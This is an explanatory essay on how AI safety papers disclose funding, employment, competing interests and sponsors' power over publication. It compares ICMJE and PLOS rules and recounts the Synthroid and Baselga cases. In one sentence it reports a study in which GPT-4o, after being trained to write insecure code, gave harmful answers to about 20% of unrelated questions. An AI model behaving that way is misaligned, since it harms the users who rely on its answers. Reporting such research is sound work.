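# Disclosure of funding, employment and publication constraints in AI safety research

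## What a disclosure statement tells a reader

A disclosure statement is a short notice, usually near the end of a research paper, in which the authors name who paid for the work and any ties they have to people or companies with a stake in the result. Some statements also say what power a sponsor had over the text. Medical journals have asked for disclosure statements for decades. AI safety research, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, has no standard practice for disclosure. Much of this research comes from employees of developers (the companies that build and sell or release advanced AI models) or from outsiders who need money or access from those developers.

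A short policy paper from September 2026 gives an idea of the information a reader usually has. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems may soon do most of the work of improving AI, that progress could then speed up enormously, and that policymakers should consider making companies report on it. Of the 22 authors, one lists OpenAI as his institution, one Microsoft, one Anthropic, and one both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. The other eighteen list universities, research institutes and policy organisations. The acknowledgments thank four named people and the staff of GovAI, a non-profit where the lead author works, for comments, and two more people for the figures and a Chinese translation. They do not name a funder.

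A reader cannot learn from the byline who paid for those eighteen authors' time, or whether any of them advises a developer or holds its shares. The byline also does not show what the author with two affiliations does for Anthropic, whether any of the three companies read the draft and could have asked for changes, or whether any author has signed a contract that limits what they may say in public. The missing information does not suggest wrongdoing.

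A paper lists only the affiliations each author chose to give. *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 preprint by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, lists Thore Graepel under both Google DeepMind and University College London. A paper from three months later lists him only under University College London. He may have left the company over the summer, or he may have written the later paper in his university role; the byline doesn't show which. The preprint is clearer about another author, Cole Wyeth, with a note that he did the work while at Google DeepMind.

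*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) has a fuller disclosure, which in a few lines answers most of the questions the other byline leaves open. Its completed checklist covers research funding, free computing power or model access, past and present employers, shares, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models, whether or not the authors think these mattered. One author reported that he works for NatWest Group, a bank, and that it had no role in the research. Another named a Swiss National Science Foundation grant, which also paid about $70 for access to the models, and stated that no AI company gave money, computing power or access.

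### Four kinds of fact

A disclosure statement can give a reader four kinds of information: who paid for the research, whom the authors work for or hold shares in, who could change or stop the publication, and what the authors may not say in public. Each should make a reader doubt something different, but people often lump them together as "independence".

A funding statement names whoever paid for or otherwise supported the work reported. For example, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has a footnote thanking three foundations. Sponsorship affects, first of all, which studies exist. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism called industrial selection, in which a company chooses from a varied pool of honest researchers, funds those whose views and methods already suit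 it, and otherwise leaves them alone. This tilts the published record even though nobody distorts a result, and the tilt grows as the funded researchers win promotion. A reader who learns that a company paid for a study should therefore ask which other studies went unfunded, as well as whether the results are right.

A university affiliation is a poor guide to a paper's industry ties, because companies can fund laboratories that have no company staff. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) identified funding for 61% of papers at leading AI conferences, with large technology companies funding 10% on average. It treats funding as a more precise sign of industry influence than affiliation.

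Employment and shareholdings belong in a paper's competing interests statement, which lists relationships that could be seen to influence the paper, including ties to companies that did not fund it. A salary or shareholding can affect the author's judgement across several projects, whereas a grant may cover only one. A former employee now at a university may still hold shares in the old employer, and so gain or lose money depending on what the public thinks of it.

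A declaration of no competing interests can be unreliable. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports a manual check of papers in that neighbouring field, in which only 13% declared any competing interest. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared none, 42% had industry ties they could have disclosed. There is no reason to assume that the same figure applies to AI safety research.

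A publication constraint is any term or rule that lets someone other than the authors delay, change or stop publication. A common form is pre-publication review, in which an employer, a funder or whoever supplied access reads the manuscript before release, with or without the power to block it. Such terms belong in a role-of-sponsor statement, which describes what the funder did in the study's design, analysis, writing and publication.

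A publication constraint may keep some papers from readers. Suppose a company runs ten sound studies of its product, four of them find harm, and it publishes only the other six. Each published paper is accurate, but together they give readers the wrong picture of the product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a possible real case. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell after the platform banned several key accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, so an outsider cannot tell whether this was the company's first attempt or the first that worked, though they suspect the latter.

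A company can have good reasons to withhold safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists several. Details of a defence can help people get round it. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, which would make the method valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. And sometimes nobody wants to put in the effort of writing a paper. A reader who learns of a constraint therefore knows that results may be missing, but not whether they were embarrassing.

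The last kind of fact, what the authors may not say, affects their interviews, testimony and answers at conferences much more than the paper itself. In the *Fortune* article *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who co-wrote the September paper, said AI companies have often not put safeguards on the systems they run internally. Both list GovAI as an affiliation. The byline doesn't show whether a co-author employed by one of those companies would have been free to say the same, so a reader can't tell whether that co-author's silence reflects disagreement, tact or a contract.

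### Having a conflict of interest is not misconduct

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow. According to ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, a potential conflict exists when a secondary interest, such as financial gain, may influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as patients' welfare or the validity of research. Money is the easiest secondary interest to spot, but the committee also counts personal rivalries, academic competition and intellectual beliefs. By this definition, a researcher at a non-profit whose career depends on the claim that AI is dangerous also has a secondary interest.

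The definition uses the word "may" and so describes a person's position, leaving open how they acted in it. Someone with a large stake can judge correctly, and in AI the stake and the expertise often come from the same job, since the people who know most about an unreleased model are generally paid by its developer. ICMJE does consider it misconduct to deliberately leave out a relationship that the journal's form asks about. The committee accepts that people will disagree over which relationships matter, and asks for disclosure so that readers can decide.

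The September paper shows why that decision is hard to make from job titles. It recommends that policymakers consider reporting duties and outside audits for companies at the frontier. These would be expensive and burdensome for OpenAI and Anthropic, so support from their employees looks like a statement against interest. But Chan and colleagues also warn that badly made rules could let a government slow everyone except a favoured company, and supporting a rule that hurts a company's rivals more than the company itself is not against its interest. The paper also relies on evidence from an interested party. Its figure for how much of Anthropic's code AI systems now write comes from a company report, and one of that report's two authors, Jack Clark, also co-wrote the paper. A patient reader can work this out from the reference list, but a competing interests statement would say it directly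 and could add information the list doesn't contain, such as shareholdings.

Disclosing a conflict of interest tells people about it but doesn't change it. Managing a conflict means changing who does what, so that the secondary interest has less influence. Forbidding a conflict means ruling out the arrangement that creates it. ICMJE uses all three. Authors disclose their relationships on a form, and editors and reviewers step aside from manuscripts where they have a potential conflict. Authors should also avoid agreements with sponsors, including non-profit ones, that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish when and where they choose.

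If a developer's employee has tested the developer's own model, disclosure would mean printing the employer's name and any shares the employee holds. Managing the conflict of interest might mean having an outsider with no shares repeat the analysis. A ban would mean that the employee publishes nothing on that model, which has the greatest drawback because readers lose what the employee knows. Disclosure takes little effort, but readers must work out how much to discount the result, usually with very little information.

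### Two kinds of silence

A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing specified confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising a party, even when the criticism is based only on public information. A former employee who calls the company reckless after reading a public incident report may break a non-disparagement agreement without revealing anything confidential. Revealing an unreleased test result breaks a non-disclosure agreement, even in a statement that praises the company.

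Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* describes two kinds of agreement that can restrict what AI company employees say. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. A few weeks earlier, news broke that OpenAI made departing employees choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement and risking the loss of equity they had already earned.

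Confidentiality is the easier duty to defend, since any company has secrets worth keeping, but disputes over it are hard for outsiders to assess. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, went public. Balesni says the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies ever sharing its intellectual property (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak says he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job (Kelvin Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026). METR is an external evaluator, an organisation outside a developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims, and OpenAI had brought it in to investigate a security incident. OpenAI says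 the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with speaking out. Outsiders can't easily judge between these accounts, because a duty of confidentiality tends to hide what the three shared.

### Who publishes AI safety research, and where

Strauss and colleagues counted safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They found 383 with company authors and 795 with university authors. Their definition of safety is broad, and the count covers only those eleven institutions, so it does not give the companies' share of the whole field. The universities had more papers in total, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each drew far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities.

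Non-profits such as METR and GovAI also do evaluations and policy research, and governments have set up their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. People from several of these groups often write papers together. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), for example, has authors from non-profits, universities and the UK institute. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with none before the training.

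The same paper shows how late a journal's disclosure rules can take effect. Betley and colleagues first released the finding in February 2025 as a preprint, a paper posted online without peer review. A version followed at ICML, a large machine learning conference. By the time *Nature* published the journal article in January 2026, with a pointer to a competing interests statement, other groups had built on the result.

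Much safety research is never published in a journal. Developers post studies on their own websites, along with system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a new model. Other researchers post results on forums such as LessWrong. OpenAlex, a large open index of scholarly work, leaves out papers that appear only on company websites. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in it, so they had to collect those from the company's site. As a rough indication of the proportions, eleven of the 92 references in the September 2026 paper are journal articles, and at least fourteen are documents that OpenAI or Anthropic issued.

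## What journals require authors to say about money and relationships

Many medical journals collect disclosures on a standard form maintained by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The ICMJE requires its member journals to use the form and encourages other journals to adopt it. Each journal then publishes either the completed forms or a statement with the same information.

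### What the ICMJE form covers

ICMJE's current *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* has thirteen items. For each one, an author names every organisation concerned or ticks a box marked "None". The author can also add comments, such as whether a payment went to them or to their university.

Item 1 covers all support for the manuscript itself, however long ago it began. This includes funding, study materials, medical writing services and payment of journal publication fees. An AI researcher would probably list free access to a model here, since the model is the material under study.

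The other twelve items cover relationships from the past 36 months beyond support for the paper. They include grants and contracts (item 2), royalties and licences (3), consulting fees (4), payment for lectures, writing or educational events (5), payment for expert testimony (6) and support for travel or meetings (7). Item 8 covers patents, including those the author plans to apply for. Item 9 covers advisory boards and data safety monitoring boards, which review a clinical trial's results as they come in. Item 10 covers paid or unpaid leadership roles in any other board, society, committee or advocacy group. Item 11 covers shares and stock options, and item 12 covers gifts, equipment, drugs and services. Item 13 covers any other interest, financial or not.

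ICMJE wants authors to read these items broadly and list any relationship with a company or non-profit whose interests the manuscript could affect. ICMJE's example is a paper on how common high blood pressure is. Its author should list ties to every maker of blood pressure drugs, even if the paper mentions no drugs. By the same logic, someone who tests one developer's model should also list consulting work for that developer's rivals. Authors should list anything they are unsure about.

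For the September 2026 paper on automated AI research, these forms would have shown whether any of the eighteen authors without a company affiliation advised a developer or owned shares in one.

ICMJE's recommendations list employment first among financial relationships, but the form has no separate line for it. This may not matter much for current staff, whose employer normally appears in the byline. It matters more for people who have changed jobs, and people in this field move between companies, non-profits and universities. A researcher who left a developer two years ago, and whose only relevant tie was the salary, could truthfully tick "None" for items 2 to 12. The old job would be disclosed only if the researcher thought to mention it under item 13, the catch-all.

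### Why funding and interests go in separate statements

ICMJE asks that a paper's funding statement list only direct support for the work described, and that everything else go in the competing interests statement. The funding statement should also separate money for the study from money for a person's time. In ICMJE's model statement, one organisation funds the study and another pays for a named doctor's hours on it.

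Suppose a university researcher uses a foundation grant to test a chatbot, and also earns consulting fees from a company that sells a competing chatbot. The foundation belongs in the funding statement and the company in the competing interests statement. If the paper had only a funding statement, the study would look free of commercial ties. A single combined list might lead readers to think the company had paid for the study, and to wonder whether it had chosen the questions or seen the draft. The company had no part in the study, but its fees could influence the researcher's judgement.

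*Disclosure of Funding Sources*, a policy of the non-profit open-access publisher PLOS, requires authors to name each funder, give the grant number and describe the funder's role, or state that it had none. If a funder also has a stake in the result, authors must declare that again in the competing interests statement. PLOS publishes the funding statement both on the article's page and in its metadata, the article's machine-readable record, which makes it much easier to tally who funds what across thousands of papers.

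### How the form changed

Before 2009, medical journals each had their own way of asking authors about competing interests. The editors of the ICMJE journals complained in a joint editorial that the same author could report different things to different journals without meaning to hide anything. *Uniform format for disclosure of competing interests in ICMJE journals* (Drazen, Van Der Weyden and colleagues, 2009) introduced a common form to fix this. The form had four parts: ties to companies that supported the work, ties to companies with an interest in the general area over the previous 36 months, similar ties held by a spouse or by children under 18, and relevant non-financial associations.

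The current form still separates support for the paper from other ties from the past 36 months. It no longer has questions about family, such as a spouse's job or shares. The editors' first two questions in 2009 covered only commercial entities, but the current form explicitly includes non-profits. This second change may matter more for AI safety research, because so much of the money comes from foundations.

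ICMJE proposed a new disclosure form in May 2020 and released an updated version in February 2021. Under the 2020 draft, authors had to mark each relationship as "directly related" or only "topically related" to the work. For a paper on one diabetes drug, a fee for a lecture on diagnosing diabetes would have been topically related. The current form doesn't require these labels. Authors list direct support for the work under item 1 and everything else under the later items, so they don't have to make a judgement that would probably vary from person to person.

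The latest change came in January, when ICMJE (2026) added a sentence telling authors to leave out funders and affiliations that did not contribute to the work, because listing them would mislead readers. An author might otherwise name a prestigious institute that had no part in the study, or credit a grant that did not pay for the paper.

This new rule is sensible, but it makes the byline less informative about the author. A researcher might work part-time for a university and part-time for a developer, and write a paper entirely in the university role. If the developer contributed nothing, only the university belongs in the byline, and the tie to the developer has to appear in the competing interests statement. If the paper has no such statement, as is common for AI papers posted online, following the rule to the letter removes the only visible sign of the tie.

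### Where journals differ

Readers now have to check a journal's own policy to find out whether it follows the ICMJE recommendations. Until May 2025 the committee kept a list of journals that claimed to follow them, but it no longer does.

*Nature* and *Science* adopted financial disclosure rules in stages, partly under pressure. *Nature* had no policy on authors' financial interests until August 2001, when its editor, Philip Campbell, announced one (Nicholson (2001), *Beware a conflict of interest*). Two years later, more than thirty scientists and the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American consumer group, wrote to both journals about cases in which articles had not mentioned their authors' ties to drug and biotechnology companies (CSPI's *Journal editors urged to disclose conflicts of interest*). According to The Scientist's *Journals 'Fess Up to Authors' Financial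 Conflicts*, *Nature* tightened its rules in response, and *Science* specified that all authors must disclose every source of funding in a short statement suitable for publication with the article. *Nature* did not announce a policy on non-financial interests until 2018 (Nature Digest's *学術界サバイバル術入門 学術誌の編集方針改定に対処する②* (2023)).

PLOS goes further than the ICMJE form in several places. PLOS's *Competing Interests* covers interests from within five years of the research or the writing of the article, and older ones too if people could reasonably think they still mattered. The main differences are these:

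| | ICMJE form | PLOS policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 36 months; no limit for support of the paper itself | Five years, plus older interests that could still matter |
| Employment | No line of its own | Named |
| Shares | Named | Named |
| Advocacy groups | Leadership roles | Membership |
| Personal relationships | No line of its own | Friends, relatives, mentors and adversaries involved in the paper or its review |
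| Personal beliefs | No line of its own | Political, religious, ideological and other convictions |

The PLOS rules would require a researcher who left an AI developer two years ago to declare the job. They would also require this of a researcher who left four years ago, even though that job would fall outside the 36 months covered by the ICMJE form.

PLOS also extends its rules to readers, who must declare their interests when they comment on an article. For some conflicts, PLOS does not think disclosure is enough. It refuses any paper if a tobacco company paid any of the research costs or the authors' salaries. Its editors also turn down commissioned articles and other non-research pieces if they know of an interest that could introduce bias, though a research paper by an author with the same interest can still appear if the author declares it. The difference makes some sense, because an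 opinion piece has no data or methods for a sceptical reader to check.

Beliefs are the most contentious item, and most journals don't name them. *Public health journals' requirements for authors to disclose funding* surveyed 173 journals, of which 163 had a policy on conflicts of interest. Of those policies, 56% required authors to disclose at least one kind of non-financial interest. Personal relationships were the most common kind, named in 33% of the policies. Political interests appeared in 13%, ideological interests in 7%, and personal opinions or beliefs in 4%.

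PLOS asks authors to declare convictions that might interfere with unbiased publication, but there are good reasons to be wary of asking for this. A researcher who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has a conviction about the topic of nearly every paper they write, and so does a colleague who thinks the danger is nonsense. Each author has to judge whether their own beliefs interfere, which few people think theirs do, and an editor can't check the answer.

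*Disclosing and Managing Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Scientific Publications* suggests that journals should tell authors which non-financial interests to disclose, because people find these interests hard to recognise and define. Examples include leading or advising a non-governmental organisation, giving expert testimony, and being involved in a lawsuit. These are all activities that someone else can verify. An author would disclose sitting on the board of a group that campaigns to slow AI down, or giving it technical advice, but not a private opinion that AI should slow down. This leaves out some information about the author, but the information that is disclosed is much more reliable.

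None of these lists is designed for authors who have agreed to keep quiet about something. A consulting contract may forbid a researcher from naming the client, and the ICMJE form has no box for an interest the author cannot reveal. The author can break the contract, omit the interest or not submit the paper. Cambridge University Press does include "contractual" interests among those that authors should declare, along with financial, political and religious ones. A non-disparagement agreement with a former employer seems to qualify, but authors would have to think of it unprompted.

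### Enforcement and the Baselga case

Journals usually do not check what authors disclose. The author ticks a box at the end of the ICMJE form to certify that they have answered every question. Rita Redberg, the editor of *JAMA Internal Medicine*, told ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, that her journal does not routinely check disclosures because it lacks the resources.

The written penalties for failing to disclose can be severe. ICMJE treats deliberate omission as misconduct. PLOS may reject a manuscript immediately, and it issues a public notice if an undeclared interest is discovered after publication. It may also reconsider its decision to accept an article if missing or incorrect funding information might have affected peer review. The Association of American Medical Colleges worked on its own common disclosure system but created no new penalties for it. Its *Harmonization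 of Financial Disclosure Reporting in Biomedical Journals* refers journals to existing remedies, which range from corrections and statements of concern to retractions and formal apologies.

In practice, many journals only have the author correct the record when a disclosure is missing. One reason is that misconduct depends on intent, and it is hard to disprove an author's claim that they forgot or misunderstood what was relevant.

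José Baselga's case shows how much a researcher can leave undisclosed before anyone notices. Baselga was the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and one of the world's most prominent breast cancer researchers. In 2018 ProPublica and *The New York Times* compared his papers with Open Payments, a federal database in which drug and device companies report their payments to doctors. He had received nearly $3.5 million from nine companies between August 2013 and the end of 2017. Most of it came from the Swiss drugmaker Roche, which had bought a company he partly owned.

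Baselga had published nearly 180 papers since 2013 and disclosed no industry ties in about 60% of them, including 87% of those from 2017. In a 2015 *New England Journal of Medicine* article on a Roche-sponsored trial of a Roche drug, he declared that he had nothing to disclose, while fourteen of his co-authors reported ties to Roche.

Baselga accepted that he had been inconsistent, but said the lapses were unintentional and much of his industry work was publicly known. He agreed to correct 17 papers but argued that another 62 needed no disclosure because they reported conceptual or early laboratory work. That argument has some basis, since journals ask for relevant interests and people differ over what is relevant. But early results help companies decide which drugs to pursue, and in about two-thirds of the papers where he listed no industry ties, at least one co-author evidently saw a reason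 to list some.

He lost his hospital post within days of the first report, according to ProPublica. In December he also resigned under pressure as one of the two editors in chief of *Cancer Discovery*, where he had published articles without disclosing company ties. The American Association for Cancer Research, which publishes the journal, had concluded that he fell short of its disclosure standards (Thomas and Ornstein, 2018, *Top Cancer Doctor Resigns as Editor of Medical Journal*).

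The usual sanctions for authors played little part in Baselga's case. The association warns on its disclosure forms that undeclared interests can lead to a three-year publishing ban, but it told reporters that it had never barred anyone. The journals began to review his papers only after reporters contacted them. Baselga lost two senior positions over his omissions. A less prominent author would not have had such positions to lose and would probably not have attracted the attention of two newsrooms.

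### How often authors leave things out

The number of papers without a disclosure is easy to count but hard to interpret. Klitzman, Chin and colleagues, in *Disclosures of funding sources and conflicts of interest in published HIV/AIDS research*, examined 221 articles from 2007 on HIV research with human subjects in India, Thailand, Nigeria and Uganda. About two-thirds (150) named a funding source or stated that there was none, but only 44 (20%) disclosed anything about conflicts of interest. Some authors in the other 80% surely had nothing to declare, and the articles appeared before the ICMJE journals had a common disclosure form. But readers of those articles couldn't tell whether an author had no conflicts or had not disclosed them.

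Counting the payments that authors fail to disclose requires an independent record of who paid whom, which the Open Payments database provides for American medicine. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* used it to check 247 American physicians who had written studies of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. Of these, 149 had received more than $100 over three years. In that group, 28 declared a conflict, 101 stated that they had none, and 20 made no statement.

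That is a failure rate of about 80%, though many of the sums were small. The largest group, 54 physicians, had received between $100 and $1,000 and declared nothing. A few hundred dollars could be a handful of meals, which an author might honestly not consider a conflict.

*Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars*, which covers treatments for inflammatory bowel disease, found much better disclosure. In its sample, 116 of 283 authors had received payments relevant to their papers. Of those 116, 89 disclosed all the payments, 12 disclosed some and 15 disclosed none, so roughly a quarter left something out. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from what each counted as a payment worth disclosing, since a low threshold counts many trivial sums as omissions. ProPublica cites a study of cancer trials whose result is closer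 to the lower figure. A third of the authors in its sample had not reported all payments from the trials' sponsors.

Disclosure rates also depend on the denominator. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* covers talks at an American surgical society's meetings in 2023 and 2024, where speakers show their disclosures on a slide. It reports that 88% of authors disclosed properly, because only 82 of 683 had significant interests that they did not disclose. But just 165 of the 683 had significant interests, and about half of them (82) disclosed nothing. Of the 83 who made a disclosure, 37 had a payment in the database from a company missing from their slide.

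Open Payments has large gaps. Companies without an approved product do not have to report payments, so the database omits the nearly $250,000 in cash and stock options that Baselga received for sitting on the board of Infinity Pharmaceuticals, a start-up with no approved drug. The pelvic mesh study had to leave out authors who were not physicians or not American, because the database would not list them. The database also would not list a computer scientist's consulting fees from an AI developer.

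## What journals require about a sponsor's power over publication

A sponsor's power over a paper is harder to trace than a payment because it usually comes from a contract that only the parties have read. If the sponsor blocks publication entirely, there is no paper in which to disclose that power. Medical journals tightened their rules on these contracts after researchers had public disputes with the companies that had funded their work.

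### The Synthroid dispute

The drug company Boots funded Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to study Synthroid, its brand of levothyroxine. Levothyroxine treats people who produce too little thyroid hormone. Her team rotated 24 patients through Synthroid, a rival brand and two generic versions. The cheaper drugs worked just as well, and the team estimated that switching to them could save Americans up to $356 million a year.

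Dong sent Boots the results in 1990, and the company spent the next four years trying to discredit the study and keep it out of print. Drummond Rennie (1997), a deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, described the campaign in an editorial, *Thyroid Storm*, using university memos. In one memo from 1992, the head of a UCSF department called the company's dealings with Dong "harassment" meant to prevent publication of results it did not like. Boots said the study was seriously flawed, but UCSF found that the team had worked rigorously and kept to the contract, and that Boots had known about the few minor deviations. The study also passed peer review at *JAMA*.

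*JAMA* was about to print Dong's paper in 1995 when she withdrew it. Her contract had a nondisclosure clause, and Knoll, which by then owned Synthroid, was threatening to sue her team and the university for breaking it. According to The Nation, the company had meanwhile published the UCSF data in a different journal, with a much more favorable conclusion. A doctor who looked up the evidence would have found the company's interpretation of Dong's data and no sign that she disagreed with it.

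The paper came out in April 1997, after Louis Sullivan, a former US health secretary, helped negotiate its release. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997), reported that the delay may have cost American consumers more than $2 billion. That figure is not far below seven years of savings at the team's highest estimate, so it assumes that most patients would have switched as soon as they could. A class action on behalf of Synthroid users followed, and *The Nation* reports that the company offered to settle for nearly $100 million.

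Rennie concluded that researchers should not sign contracts that let a sponsor veto publication, according to a report at the time in the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. This is good advice, but it is hard for one researcher to follow alone. If Dong had refused the clause, Boots could have funded somebody else.

### The editors' statement of 2001

Four years later, the editors of eleven medical journals, including *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, tried to solve that problem together. They published a statement, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* (2001), through ICMJE. It cites the Synthroid editorial and James Kahn and colleagues' trial of an experimental HIV treatment, which *JAMA* had published the year before. The treatment's maker, the Immune Response Corporation, had tried to stop that paper too.

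The editors thought researchers were losing their bargaining power. Drug companies had found that contract research organisations, private firms that run trials for a fee, did the work for less money and with less trouble than universities. In 2000 these firms received 60% of drug companies' research grants in the United States. Universities were competing for the rest, and some of their researchers signed contracts that gave them little say in a trial's design, no access to the raw data and a limited part in interpreting it. They signed because they knew the sponsor would find someone else if they refused.

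In the statement, the editors said they would not review or publish a paper if the study's terms gave the sponsor sole control of the data or let it withhold publication, a condition no single researcher could have imposed. Authors without access to the data can't check the analysis that appears under their names, and a sponsor that can withhold publication can keep even a correct analysis from readers, as happened to Dong.

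The condition applies to what the contract allows the sponsor to do, whether or not the sponsor does it. Editors receive only the papers that sponsors have let through, so if journals objected only when a sponsor had blocked something, they would almost never have a case to object to. Under the 2001 condition, a company that hopes to publish a favourable trial in *The Lancet* has to give up its veto before it knows the results, so it cannot veto publication if they are unfavourable. How well this works depends on how much companies want to publish in the journals that set the condition.

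The editors did think a sponsor should have the right to read a manuscript for a defined period, "for example, 30 to 60 days", so that it could file for any further patents it needed. Unlike a right of approval, a fixed review period ends even if the sponsor objects to the paper. If an external evaluator tested a developer's model under a contract that gave the developer 45 days to read the draft, the contract would seem to meet the editors' standard. A contract that required the developer's consent would not, even if the developer had always consented. The statement mentions only patents as a reason for delay. It doesn't cover the reason an AI developer would be most likely to give, that the draft contains details that could help someone misuse the model.

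According to the statement, the final paper should reflect the contributions and perspective of authors employed by the sponsor, like those of the other authors. But the sponsor must not directly or indirectly obstruct publication of the full results, including data that make its product look bad. The editors added that government agencies can also censor research they have paid for, especially when it seems to contradict current policy.

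The editors assume in this passage that the sponsor employs only some of the authors. If it employs all of them, none has an independent right to publish, and the sponsor can withhold the work by assigning them to something else. Read literally, the refusal to publish would then cover most in-house company research, though the editors probably didn't mean that. The question matters much more in AI safety research, where papers written entirely by a developer's staff are common and the developer decides through internal review what is published.

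#### How firm the rule was

The editors printed the revised section of their common rules directly below the statement, and its wording is softer. The statement says "we will not review or publish" such articles, while the rules say only that editors "may choose not to consider" a paper whose sponsor has claimed the power to decide on publication. A journal could therefore follow the rules and still print a paper that the statement rules out.

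Under the rules, authors were also supposed to describe the sponsor's role in the study's design, the handling and interpretation of the data, the writing, and the decision to submit, or to say that the sponsor had none. The editors compared the bias that a closely involved sponsor might introduce to other weaknesses of method, and noted that some journals therefore described the sponsor's role in the methods section, where a reader judging the study is more likely to see it. Editors could ask authors to sign a statement that they had full access to the data and took responsibility for the analysis, and were encouraged to look at the contract before accepting a paper.

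Universities did not immediately change their contracts to meet the ICMJE standards. Between November 2001 and January 2002, researchers at Duke University surveyed 108 American medical schools and teaching hospitals about their agreements with sponsors. Few agreements met the standards, according to Relias Media's *Duke: Industry-sponsored studies may be trouble*. The lead author, Kevin Schulman, told Duke Health that the team had not expected full compliance but was surprised by how poorly the agreements protected investigators' independence. The survey began only a few months after the ICMJE statement, so it mostly shows what universities had accepted until then.

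*Drug trial agreements called into question* (Croasdale, 2005) reports on a later survey, in which Michelle Mello and colleagues asked American medical institutions about their standards for trial agreements. Most no longer let a sponsor suppress negative results, but many still let sponsors influence publication in other ways. This looks like progress on the worst kind of clause. The survey doesn't show that the editors caused it, since the Synthroid case had also given universities reason to read their contracts more carefully. A survey of standards also can't show what a particular university agreed to when a large grant was at stake.

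### What ICMJE asks for now

Under the current recommendations, a published article should name its sources of support and explain their role in the study design, the handling and interpretation of the data, and the writing. It should also report "any restrictions regarding the submission of the report for publication", or state that there were no such restrictions or involvement. Authors provide this information in addition to the form listing their financial relationships.

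The part about restrictions improves on the 2001 wording, which covered the sponsor's role in the decision to submit. Under that wording, a sponsor that held a veto but never used it could truthfully say it had played no role in the decision. It would now have to report the veto. This is more useful to readers, because a veto affects which studies appear, including the ones the sponsor liked.

ICMJE also asks that articles state whether the authors had access to the study data and, if so, what kind of access, how extensive it was and whether it continues. Continuing access matters because an author whose access ended on publication can't recheck the data if critics later question a result.

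A journal may require authors to share their sponsor agreements with it in confidence. An editor can then compare the contract with what the authors have said about it, which would catch dishonest statements and misreadings of the legal language. Readers still don't see the contract, so they have to trust that the editor asked for it and read it carefully, neither of which the recommendations require.

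The recommendations also say that policies dictating where authors may publish violate academic freedom. Because the rule on agreements covers non-profit sponsors as well as companies, this seems to apply to a foundation that allows its grantees to publish only in certain journals. The recommendations offer no exception, even if the foundation has a good reason, such as making results free to read.

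#### The changes of January 2026

Until recently, ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* only advised authors against agreements that restrict their access to data or their freedom to publish. The April 2025 edition says that authors "should avoid" such agreements.

In January 2026 the ICMJE revised Section II.B of its recommendations and described the change as one to its guidance on sponsor agreements and academic freedom. Its annotated copy shows one word replaced by "must", with a pointer to a new section on access to data. The replaced word was most likely the "should" in "should avoid", since that sentence deals with both sponsor agreements and data. If so, the ICMJE now requires researchers to avoid the agreements described in that sentence, which it previously only advised.

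Under the new section III.L.2, all authors should be able to review the data that support the results. If a paper has both academic and non-academic authors, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Agreements for sponsored research should expressly provide for authors' access to the data. Editors may ask which authors had access and took part in the analysis.

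The second of these requirements is the most demanding. Under the new text, a particular person outside the company must have opened the data. A general promise of access is easier to make, and a busy professor may never use it. The same standard could apply to a chatbot paper written jointly by a university and a developer. At least one university author would have to see the conversation logs or test outputs, not just a table of percentages from the developer.

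The section is still limited because it uses "should" throughout and calls for the academic to be able to join in the analysis without addressing whether they did. It also appears in *Clinical Trials*, a part of the ICMJE recommendations whose other rules concern trials. The wording about authors and data is general, but an editor handling a laboratory study or a survey could reasonably think it doesn't apply.

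Enforcement is up to each journal. ICMJE encourages journals outside its membership to follow its recommendations, but says it has no authority to monitor or enforce this.

#### Registering trials in advance

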